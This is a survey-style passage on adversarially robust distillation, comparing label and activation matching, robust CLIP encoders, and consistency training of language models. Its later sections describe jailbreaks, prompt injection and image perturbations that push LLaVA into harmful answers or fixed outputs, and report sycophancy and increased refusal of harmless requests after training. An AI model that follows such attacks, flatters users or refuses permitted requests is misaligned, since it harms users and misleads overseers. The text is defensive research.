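*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes which images the teacher labels. Its method, CGARD, searches for two perturbed versions of each image. The first challenges the student. The second is teacher-favourable, meaning that the teacher's cross-entropy with the true label is no higher than on the clean image. The search maximises the gap between the student's output on the first image and the teacher's output on the second. The student then trains on the first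 image using the teacher's labels for both, with a weight of 0.3 on the label from the second.

With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher at 54.33%, a ResNet-18 student reached 52.46% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.02% for AdaAD. Its clean accuracy was 1.32 points lower. Across two students and two data sets, the gains over the best other method ranged from 0.44 to 0.72 points. Finding the teacher's image first and the student's afterwards, instead of searching for both jointly, reduced the result to 51.01%.

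CGARD does not directly address the problem of strong teachers. Li and colleagues used a single, moderately robust teacher for each data set. Their teacher-favourable labels are also at least as confident in the correct class as the clean ones, and according to the unlearnable-set theory, this would be harmful if the teacher were already overconfident.

### Whether the failure is peculiar to labels

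Little evidence shows whether activations and labels differ in this respect. SmaraAD builds its heat maps from the teacher's last feature maps, so its students match something like activations, and they improved slightly with the stronger teacher. But they also matched ranks instead of probabilities, and either change could explain the improvement.

There is more evidence for gradients. Lee and colleagues tested their indirect gradient term, which compares how the outputs of teacher and student change between two perturbed images, with several public teachers of different robustness on CIFAR-100. The students trained with the term were the most robust in every case. With ARD alone, a teacher at 30.57% produced a better ResNet-18 student than one at 38.83% (25.74% against 24.77%), but when the gradient term was added, the stronger teacher produced the better student (28.79% against 27.84%).

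On CIFAR-10, the gradient term did not solve the problem when the student still copied the teacher's labels. In the 15-teacher comparison, adding it to AdaAD raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. The Bartoldson teacher's student reached 44.75%, compared with 53.45% for the Chen teacher's student.

Lee and colleagues also added the term to plain adversarial training, where the student learns from true labels and the term is the teacher's only contribution. This is the closest their experiments come to testing gradients alone. The table compares the Chen teacher, at 56.94%, with the Cui teacher, at 67.73%, on CIFAR-10.

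| Training | ResNet-18, Chen | ResNet-18, Cui | MobileNetV2, Chen | MobileNetV2, Cui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.49% | 45.32% | 48.11% | 44.11% |
| RSLAD | 52.13% | 48.83% | 50.44% | 47.69% |
| AdaAD | 52.79% | 50.86% | 51.36% | 48.03% |
| AdaAD with the gradient term | 54.02% | 51.29% | 52.15% | 49.08% |
| True labels with the gradient term | 49.63% | 49.85% | 48.51% | 47.00% |

When the student copies the teacher's labels, it scores two to four points lower with the more robust teacher. With true labels and the gradient term, switching to the more robust teacher raises ResNet-18's score by 0.2 points and lowers MobileNetV2's by 1.5. Most of the harm therefore seems to come through the teacher's labels, although a more robust teacher brings no clear benefit through the gradient term either.

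The true labels in the last row are as confident as labels can be, so the theory predicts that they too will make the student memorise noise. Without the gradient term, they do produce a weak ResNet-18, at 41.12%. The gradient term probably limits the damage because a robust teacher's output changes little between the two perturbed images, while the output of a student that has memorised noise would change much more.

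## Matching the teacher's activations

A student that reproduces a robust teacher's activations may learn to rely on the same properties of the image as the teacher. The two-coordinate example showed that this isn't guaranteed when the student matches the teacher only on clean images. In several experiments, however, students that never saw a perturbed image were nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks.

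### Robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the class but that an attacker can easily change. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

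$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In the two-coordinate problem, $x_1$ and $10\,x_2$ are equally useful, but only $x_1$ is robust, because the attacker can reverse the sign of $x_2$. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them, since both lower the loss by the same amount.

Ilyas and colleagues treat the penultimate activations of a deep network as its learned features, because the last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of these activations.

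### Images rebuilt from a robust network's activations

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, as far as possible, only robust features predict the label. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. Writing $g$ for its penultimate activations, they processed each training image $x$ as follows:

1. Pick another training image at random, regardless of its class.
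2. Change its pixels by 1,000 steps of gradient descent to reduce $\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$, where $x_r$ is the changed image.
3. Give $x_r$ the label of $x$.

The features of the randomly chosen image can't predict the new label, because the image was chosen without regard to its class. The features that the robust network uses can predict it, because gradient descent has copied them from $x$. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test set.

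| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a non-robust network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Images rebuilt from a non-robust network's activations gave almost no robustness, so the effect depends on the robust network, not the rebuilding. The robustness gained from a robust network's activations fades quickly as the attack budget grows. At a budget of 1.0, Vaishnavi and colleagues measured only 2.3% robust accuracy, well below the 10% expected from random guessing. They also rebuilt images from networks adversarially trained at that budget, but networks trained on those images still had only about 1% robust accuracy.

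Part of the loss comes from the rebuilt images. At a budget of 0.25, a network trained on them had 77.33% robust accuracy on its training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way and 48.27% on real test images. The first drop is ordinary overfitting, and the second comes from the difference between rebuilt and real images. A student that matches activations directly on real images avoids that difference.

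Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how robust these features are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured 18.93% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. With images rebuilt from a network that resists changes to each pixel value, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 3.52% after ordinary supervised training and 0.23% after contrastive learning, which trains a network's representation without labels. They conclude that robust features in the data may not be enough to make a model robust without some intervention in its training.

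One possible reason, given in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), is that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without using any predictive feature of the data. Filtering the training images can't remove these blind spots.

### Robust representation matching

Vaishnavi and colleagues drop the rebuilt images and put the activations into the student's loss. Their method, robust representation matching, trains on clean images only:

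$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRM}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\left(S(x),\,y\right) + \mathcal{L}_R\left(g_S(x),\,g_T(x)\right)$$

Here $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the penultimate activations of student and teacher. At each step, both networks process the same batch, and the gradient of the loss updates the student while the teacher stays fixed. On CIFAR-10, $\mathcal{L}_R$ depends on the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors:

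$$\cos(g_S, g_T) = \frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\|g_S\|\,\|g_T\|}$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), and 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3). The student therefore has to reproduce the relative strengths of the teacher's features but not their overall scale.

Vaishnavi and colleagues chose the penultimate layer partly because they share the assumption that it holds the robust features. The layer is also convenient to match because it has the same width in many architectures, and one extra layer can correct the mismatch if the widths differ.

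The label term is necessary because $\mathcal{L}_R$ doesn't depend on the student's last layer, so with $\lambda=0$ that layer would receive no gradient and keep its random initial weights. A very small $\lambda$ is enough. Robust accuracy was roughly constant for values between 0.00005 and 0.01. At higher values the label term dominated and the student became less robust, and at lower values the student classified even clean images poorly.

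The main comparison uses a ResNet-50 student and a Euclidean budget of 1.0.

| Training | Teacher | Clean | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | 82.97% | 48.49% |
| Soft labels, clean images | VGG11 | 80.12% | 20.89% |
| Soft labels, clean images | ResNet-18 | 83.72% | 2.83% |
| Activations, clean images | VGG11 | 78.53% | 47.24% |
| Activations, clean images | ResNet-18 | 80.80% | 46.18% |

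With a VGG11 teacher, matching activations instead of soft labels raised robust accuracy from 20.89% to 47.24%, close to the result of adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than with adversarial training. For the soft-label method, Vaishnavi and colleagues also trained the teachers at a temperature of 30 and gave the students no true labels. These other differences between the two methods are unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points, let alone the 43-point gap with the ResNet-18 teacher.

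Activation matching also worked when the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The student of a VGG11 had 49.30% robust accuracy and the student of a ResNet-18 had 48.67%, compared with 48.38% for adversarial training. The students' clean accuracy was lower, at 76.17% and 80.32% respectively, compared with 85.50% for adversarial training.

All these figures come from AutoPGD on the cross-entropy, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Vaishnavi and colleagues did not run the other three, which matter because the cosine does not limit the size of the student's activations. Large activations can produce large logits, which could weaken a cross-entropy attack through gradient masking.

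### MixACM: the strongest response in each channel

Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, match activations from several layers and test the result with the full AutoAttack. Each block of a convolutional network outputs a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. The method, mixup-based activated channel maps, has five steps:

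1. Blend two training images into $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$, with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and blend their labels in the same proportion. This is called mixup.
2. Pass the blended image through teacher and student.
3. For each block, keep only the largest value in each channel, which gives one number per channel.
4. Divide the resulting vector $a$ by its length.
5. Penalise the squared distance between the student's vector and the teacher's.

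Summed over the blocks, the activation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACM}} = \sum_i \left\| \frac{a_i^T}{\|a_i^T\|} - \frac{a_i^S}{\|a_i^S\|} \right\|^2$$

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so MixACM compares directions, as robust representation matching does. The complete loss adds the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 10 and gives the blended true labels a weight of 5%.

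The focus on channels comes from earlier research, which found that adversarial examples often activate channels that clean images rarely activate. Adversarial training makes the two kinds of input activate channels in more similar ways. Awais and colleagues reasoned that a student could learn this robust pattern by copying the teacher's activations.

### The bound behind MixACM

Mixup has a separate, theoretical motivation. Awais and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the student's error on perturbed test images satisfies

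$$\text{robust error} \le 2\,\tilde{\mathcal{L}} + \frac{8}{\tau}\,\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{dis}} + \text{terms for complexity and sample size}$$

$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ is the student's average training loss under the worst perturbation, and $\tau$ is the softmax temperature. $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is the average worst-case gap between the student's outputs and those of the best classifier built on the teacher's features. Computing either loss would require an inner maximisation. A second theorem shows that, for problems with two classes, the losses on blended images are upper bounds on the corresponding losses under attack, which removes the need for this maximisation.

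The second theorem needs strong assumptions. The student must classify every training image correctly and match the teacher's soft labels closely enough. The perturbation budget also can't be chosen freely, because it depends on the data. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, it is proportional to the smallest value of $|\cos(\theta, x_i)|$ over all training images, so a single image nearly perpendicular to $\theta$ reduces the guaranteed budget almost to zero.

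The second theorem also concerns soft labels on blended images and does not involve channel maxima. It therefore supports mixup, and any support for matching activations has to come from the experiments.

### Results and ablations of MixACM

The main experiment used a WideResNet-34-10 student on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. IGAM, listed in the table, matches input gradients.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
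|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Soft labels, clean images | 89.38% | 0.21% | 0.0% |
| IGAM | 88.70% | 43.00% | – |
| MixACM without mixup | 91.17% | 49.53% | 47.38% |
| MixACM | 90.76% | 56.65% | 53.93% |

MixACM was about as robust as TRADES and almost six points more accurate on clean images. However, its student had a strong public teacher, while Awais and colleagues took the figures for IGAM from its original paper, which used a different teacher. The table therefore doesn't show whether activations are a better target than gradients.

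Awais and colleagues also followed IGAM's set-up for transfer between datasets, with a teacher trained on ImageNet and a student trained on CIFAR-100. The student can't use the teacher's soft labels because the two datasets have different classes. MixACM reached 65.69% clean accuracy and 24.14% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 62.39% and 21.74% for IGAM. Adversarial training without a teacher reached 23.50% against the same attack, so the teacher mostly improved clean accuracy.

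Another experiment, with a WideResNet-16-10 student, shows how much an attack on the cross-entropy alone can miss.

| Dataset and training | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 47.28% | 44.51% |
| CIFAR-10, MixACM | 47.31% | 43.64% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 24.71% | 21.94% |
| CIFAR-100, MixACM | 27.96% | 22.02% |

On CIFAR-100, MixACM led by more than three points against the cross-entropy attack, but the lead disappeared under AutoAttack. Robust representation matching might also lose a few points more than adversarial training under AutoAttack. It seems unlikely to collapse as defensive distillation did, given how well the MixACM students held up.

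Removing parts of the method shows that the channel maxima account for most of its benefit. These results are for the WideResNet-34-10 student, with robust accuracy measured by PGD.

| Components | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 89.38% | 0.21% |
| Channel maxima | 92.87% | 48.38% |
| Channel maxima and soft labels | 91.17% | 49.53% |
| Channel maxima and mixup | 92.50% | 52.29% |
| All three | 90.76% | 56.65% |

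Awais and colleagues also tried matching the complete grids of activations instead of the maxima. This made little difference when teacher and student had similar architectures (56.12% with the grids, 56.65% with the maxima). When the student was half as wide as its teacher, the grids gave 44.95% and the maxima 48.75%. In the transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-100, the grids gave 16.20% and the maxima 24.14%. The exact positions of activations seem to matter little for robustness, and requiring the student to copy them reduces robustness when the networks or datasets differ.

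### Early, middle and late layers

Awais and colleagues then varied which layers the student matched. They trained all these students with mixup and soft labels as well, and again measured robust accuracy against PGD.

| Layers matched | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 86.00% | 0.31% |
| Early block | 86.36% | 17.24% |
| Middle block | 88.30% | 39.37% |
| Late block | 91.18% | 33.13% |
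| Early and middle blocks | 88.15% | 41.92% |
| Middle and late blocks | 90.69% | 52.79% |
| All three blocks | 90.69% | 56.15% |
| All three blocks and the first layer | 90.76% | 56.65% |

Matching the middle block helped robustness most, while matching the late block helped clean accuracy most. Matching both gave far better robustness than matching either alone. Matching the first layer barely helped, probably because that layer detects only simple patterns such as edges.

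The student trained to match the first layer's activations had almost no robustness, which also bears on the theory. It had mixup and soft labels but hardly any useful activation target, which is close to the combination that the second theorem supports.

The late block's 33.13% seems to conflict with the result from robust representation matching, which nearly equalled adversarial training by matching only the penultimate layer. The two experiments used different teachers, students and label weights, and MixACM's soft labels may have interfered with the activation target. Matching several layers seems safer, but the best layer probably depends on the networks.

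### Why activations transfer more than soft labels

Vaishnavi and colleagues argue that matching activations works better because the teacher is confident. Its soft labels therefore add little to the true labels, but its confidence doesn't make its activations less informative. Their results fit this explanation. When they switched from the VGG11 teacher to the more accurate ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell by 18 points for the student trained on soft labels but by only about one point for the student that matched activations.

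Confidence can't be the whole explanation, however, because when Awais and colleagues softened the labels with a temperature of 10, the student still had only 0.21% robust accuracy. The 5% weight on true labels in their standard setting may be partly responsible, since the same weight removed most of a student's robustness in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments. But the students that matched channel maxima also trained with true labels and kept their robustness.

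The ablations are evidence against another possible explanation, that activations simply provide more numbers per image. The middle block of a WideResNet has half as many channels as the late block, yet matching it transferred more robustness. The late block's complete grid has 64 values per channel, but matching complete grids was no better than matching a single maximum per channel.

A more plausible explanation is that activations differ between images of the same class. If a target is nearly the same for every cat, the student can reproduce it with any feature that identifies cats, including one that an attacker can reverse. To reproduce activations that vary from cat to cat, the student has to respond to the same image properties as the teacher. Logits also vary within a class, but each is a weighted sum of hundreds of activations, so many different sets of features can produce the same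 logits.

The extra point in the two-coordinate problem had the same effect, because it shared a class with $(1, 0.1)$ but had a different activation in the teacher.

If this explanation is right, more varied inputs should help. Mixup did raise robustness from 48.38% to 52.29% for students that matched channel maxima. Matching activations should also help less when the student trains on perturbed images, because that training penalises non-robust features directly.

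### Activation matching on perturbed images

Takahashi, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *ARDIR*, added activations to ARD, in which the student matches the teacher's clean soft label on a perturbed image. With $x'$ for the perturbed image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ARDIR}} = (1-\beta)\,D\left(S^{\tau}(x'),\,T^{\tau}(x)\right) + \beta\,d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}\left(S(x'),\,T(x)\right)$$

The second term uses LPIPS, a distance between images that closely matches human judgements of similarity. LPIPS compares activations from many layers and normalises them so that large layers don't dominate. The term trains the student to match its activations on the perturbed image to the teacher's activations on the clean one.

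Takahashi and colleagues take the target from the clean image because a robust teacher overfits less on clean images than on perturbed ones. On CIFAR-10, their teacher's clean accuracy was 85.28% on training images and 80.94% on test images, a gap of 4.3 points. Against PGD, the gap was 7.0 points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the gap was 3.1 points on clean images and 13.0 points against PGD. They tried robust and non-robust teachers with clean and perturbed images, and a robust teacher with clean images worked best. They also report that ARDIR outperformed IAD, which weights the teacher by its reliability.

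In 2024, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues studied statistics of whole batches rather than individual images in *Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap*. They compared the variance of a network's features on clean and perturbed images, and found that robust accuracy fell almost linearly as the gap between the two variances grew. A student trained with RSLAD had a larger gap than its teacher. However, the trend is weak evidence that the gap causes the vulnerability, because it runs across perturbation budgets, and we would expect a larger budget to widen the gap and lower accuracy in any case.

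Their method, STARSHIP, adds three terms to a label-matching loss:

- A covariance term makes the student's features vary together across a batch in the same way as the teacher's. The covariance matrix covers clean and perturbed images jointly.
- A Gram matrix term does something similar for predictions, by matching the similarities between the predictions for every pair of images.
- A consistency term brings the student's statistics on perturbed images closer to its own statistics on clean ones.

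A covariance matrix does not depend on the order of the images, so two networks can have equal covariances even if their features differ on every image. The label-matching loss ties the statistics to particular images. The next table gives results for ResNet-18 students of a WideResNet-28-10 teacher with 61.03% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 31.13% on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
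|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.35% | 49.40% | 26.02% |
| RSLAD | 84.42% | 51.36% | 27.52% |
| AdaAD | 86.38% | 52.36% | 27.46% |
| STARSHIP | 86.47% | 53.78% | 29.30% |
| STARSHIP with AdaAD's perturbations | 87.04% | 54.47% | 28.28% |

STARSHIP also helped when teacher and student were both ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10, the teacher had 48.90% AutoAttack accuracy, and the student trained with STARSHIP reached 52.42%, compared with 50.78% for RSLAD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, STARSHIP beat the best earlier method by only about half a point (33.18% against 32.63%).

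Only part of the gain comes from activations. With the label-matching loss alone, the student of the WideResNet reached 51.27% on CIFAR-10 and 27.23% on CIFAR-100. Adding the covariance term raised these to 52.43% and 28.60%, and the two remaining terms account for the rest of the gain. The increase of little more than one point from the covariance term is far smaller than the effect of activations on clean images, as the explanation based on variation within classes predicts. Dong and colleagues found that matching features image by image did not close the variance gap.

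*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* tests whether training can choose which layers to match. It builds on information bottleneck distillation, an earlier method that compares every chosen teacher layer with every chosen student layer on perturbed images and learns a weight for each pair. With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher trained by TRADES, a ResNet-18 student reached 83.25% clean accuracy and 51.81% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In one of two training set-ups, the learned weights became equal within about a dozen epochs. Removing the weighting left clean accuracy unchanged and gave 51.93% against AutoAttack, so learning which layers to match brought no benefit there.

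The 2026 paper also adds a second teacher trained only on clean images. The student reached 84.08% clean and 51.69% robust accuracy with the second teacher's soft labels, and 84.02% and 51.89% when it also matched that teacher's activations, so matching them made almost no difference. All these students are about as robust as the ResNet-18 that Zi and colleagues trained with RSLAD, which reached 51.49% robust accuracy with soft labels alone.

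## Targets without fixed classes: image encoders and language models

All the students so far chose from a fixed list of classes, but many widely used models have no such list. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, which other programs use for tasks the encoder's developers may not have foreseen. A language model writes text. A soft label over a few chosen classes covers only a small part of what these models can do. Robust teachers for them are also rarely available, because adversarially training one from scratch would cost too much.

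The usual solution is to use a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The student receives a perturbed version of the input and learns to match the teacher's response to the clean version. The teacher need not be robust, because it receives only clean inputs. The student starts out identical to the teacher, so it would learn nothing from clean inputs, and all its robustness has to come from the perturbed ones. Similarly, Goldblum and colleagues found that a classifier distilled from a non-robust teacher became robust only if it trained on perturbed images.

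### TeCoA: class names as labels

CLIP, the most studied image encoder in this field, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. It has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which place an image and a fitting description close together in the same space. To classify an image $x$, a user writes a prompt $t_k$ for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the class with the highest score

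$$f_k(\phi, x) = \cos\left(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\right)$$

Zero-shot classification lets a model handle new classes with only new prompts and no further training. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for vision-language models, explains why ordinary adversarial training damages this ability. Such training fits the image encoder to one-hot labels without reference to the text encoder, so the two encoders no longer share an embedding space.

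Text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA) keeps the text encoder in the loss. It fine-tunes the image encoder on ImageNet, using the embeddings of the class names as fixed reference points:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log \frac{\exp f_y(\phi, x+\delta)}{\sum_k \exp f_k(\phi, x+\delta)}$$

This is adversarial training with cosine similarities as logits. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two weaknesses. The only text the loss uses is the ImageNet class names, so training can distort an image's position relative to any other text. Cosine similarity also ignores the embedding's length, which can therefore change arbitrarily during training. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but many models built on CLIP use the unnormalized embedding.

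### FARE: the original embedding as the target

Schlarmann and colleagues drop the labels and the text encoder. Their method, fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings (FARE), uses the embedding that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2$$

As in ARD, the student receives a perturbed image and is trained to match the teacher's output for the clean one. The maximum over perturbations includes $\delta=0$, so a small loss also keeps the student's embedding of the clean image close to the teacher's, and the loss needs no separate term for clean images.

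Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this preserves the scores for every possible text $t$:

$$\left|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\right| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\max\left(\|\phi_0(x)\|_2,\,\|\phi(x)\|_2\right)}$$

The same inequality holds with $\phi(x+\delta)$ in place of $\phi(x)$. If no allowed perturbation moves the embedding further than $d$ from the original, each score changes by at most $2d/\|\phi_0(x)\|_2$. For any list of classes, the prediction stays the same if the top class leads by more than twice that amount. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so $d$ could be larger than the value found in training.

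### Zero-shot accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the large CLIP encoder ViT-L/14 with each method for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. The number after each method's name in the table is the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255. The zero-shot figures are averages over 13 other data sets, and the attack consists of the first two parts of AutoAttack.

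| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE-2 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE-4 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE leads TeCoA by about seven points in clean accuracy at either training budget, but its robustness results are mixed. Under attack at 2/255, FARE-4 is the most robust encoder, 3.6 points ahead of TeCoA-4, but at 4/255 FARE-2 is 6.5 points behind TeCoA-2. FARE-4 leads TeCoA-4 by half a point at 4/255, almost entirely because of PCAM, a two-class medical data set on which the original CLIP scores 52%, barely better than guessing. Without PCAM, both encoders average about 31%. On ImageNet, where TeCoA trained with the correct labels, TeCoA-4 is more robust than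 FARE-4 (44.3% against 33.3%).

FARE also preserves the original embedding only for images that resemble its training images. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE-4 and to 22.5% with TeCoA-4.

### Vision-language models that use the encoder

A vision-language model passes an image embedding to a language model, which can describe the picture or answer questions about it. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in two such models, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, without retraining any other part. Each score in the table is an average over two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks. Captioning scores can exceed 100, so the averages are not percentages.

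| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA-2 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| FARE-2 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE-4 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

FARE has a more consistent advantage on these tasks, as expected from its design, because the language model was trained on the original embeddings and uses both their lengths and directions. LLaVA also hallucinated fewer objects with FARE than with TeCoA. On a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in the picture, it scored 84.5 with the original encoder, 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4.

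In a more realistic attack, the attacker tries to make LLaVA output one exact sentence. This succeeded on every image with the original encoder and on none with either encoder trained at 4/255. The test used 10,000 attack steps per image because attacks with 500 steps succeeded far less often and would have overstated the models' robustness.

The robust encoders removed most of the effect of image perturbations designed to make LLaVA answer harmful requests, but they did not lower the model's baseline compliance rate. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, LLaVA answered 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 15 with FARE-4. Without any perturbation, it answered 12 with the original encoder and 13 with FARE-4.

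### Richer text and robust text encoders

Several later methods return to text but replace the bare class names. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses detailed descriptions to guide fine-tuning. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) shows why the choice of text affects robustness as well as clean accuracy. A perturbation that moves an image away from "A photo of a dog" may no longer fool CLIP when richer descriptions of a dog replace that prompt. Training on such perturbations therefore exposes the encoder only to a weak attack, so this method instead uses perturbations that lower the image's average similarity to many descriptions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on classification data sets departs too far from CLIP's pretraining and limits how well robustness transfers.

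*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares these methods after fine-tuning on image–caption pairs. FARE has higher clean accuracy than TeCoA in ten of the eleven results listed. The method based on detailed descriptions beats FARE in seven, and the paper's own method is best or joint best in nine. Text can therefore preserve clean accuracy about as well as the original embedding, which suggests that TeCoA's lower clean accuracy is due more to its narrow set of class names than to its use of language.

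All these methods protect CLIP against altered images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adversarially fine-tunes the text encoder as well, which improves zero-shot accuracy when the attacker alters the text. It trains the two encoders separately and leaves open whether an attacker who alters image and text together could still succeed.

### Consistency training of language models

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, a word or part of a word, so it does produce soft labels. But it produces a new one at each step, and each depends on the text so far. Its attackers also work differently. They add text to a request or rewrite it, with no limit comparable to 8/255. Research on consistency training covers three main problems:

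- Sycophancy is agreement with a user's mistaken opinion.
- A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.
- A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data, such as a web page, that the model processes for someone else.

In each case the model usually behaves well on a clean prompt $p$ and badly on a manipulated version $p'$, so its behaviour on $p$ can be the target for $p'$. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced the version that matches outputs, known as BCT. Training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others. The method needs a prompt without the bias, which doesn't always exist. For example, a multiple-choice question always presents its answers in some order, so there is no clean version for a model that favours the first option.

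*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares BCT with a version that matches activations. In BCT, the original model answers $p$, and the student learns by cross-entropy to give the same answer to $p'$. The target is a sampled text rather than the full probabilities, but the loss averaged over many samples would equal the cross-entropy with the teacher's soft labels.

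Activation consistency training (ACT) uses the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer of the network reads and adds to. Writing $h_{t,l}$ for that vector at token $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta$ for the student's weights and $\theta_0$ for the original ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\|h_{t,l}(p';\theta) - h_{t,l}(p;\theta_0)\right\|^2$$

The average covers all layers but only the tokens that both prompts share at their ends, because training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues included every position. ACT never uses a response, so it constrains the model only before generation begins.

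In a test before ACT training, copying activations from the clean prompt into the small model Gemma 2 2B as it processed the manipulated prompt raised the share of answers that resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying activations at a single layer raised it to only 65%, which is why ACT matches activations at all layers.

### Sycophancy and jailbreaks respond to different targets

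The table shows three of the five models that Irpan and colleagues tested, with separate training runs for sycophancy and jailbreaks. They measured sycophancy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and jailbreak success on the ClearHarm benchmark. The last column covers 105 harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Target | Resists wrong suggestion | Jailbreak success | Harmless requests answered |
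|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | none | 70.4% | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| | activations | 82.4% | 13.5% | 95.2% |
| | outputs | 80.0% | 3.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | none | 67.8% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| | activations | 80.1% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| | outputs | 79.5% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 86.0% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| | activations | 86.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| | outputs | 89.2% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

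On sycophancy, the two targets differed by at most 2.5 points for every model. On jailbreaks, output targets worked better for all five models, often by a wide margin, but made them refuse more harmless requests, with the largest increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irpan and colleagues had added no data to discourage such refusals and expect that doing so would help.

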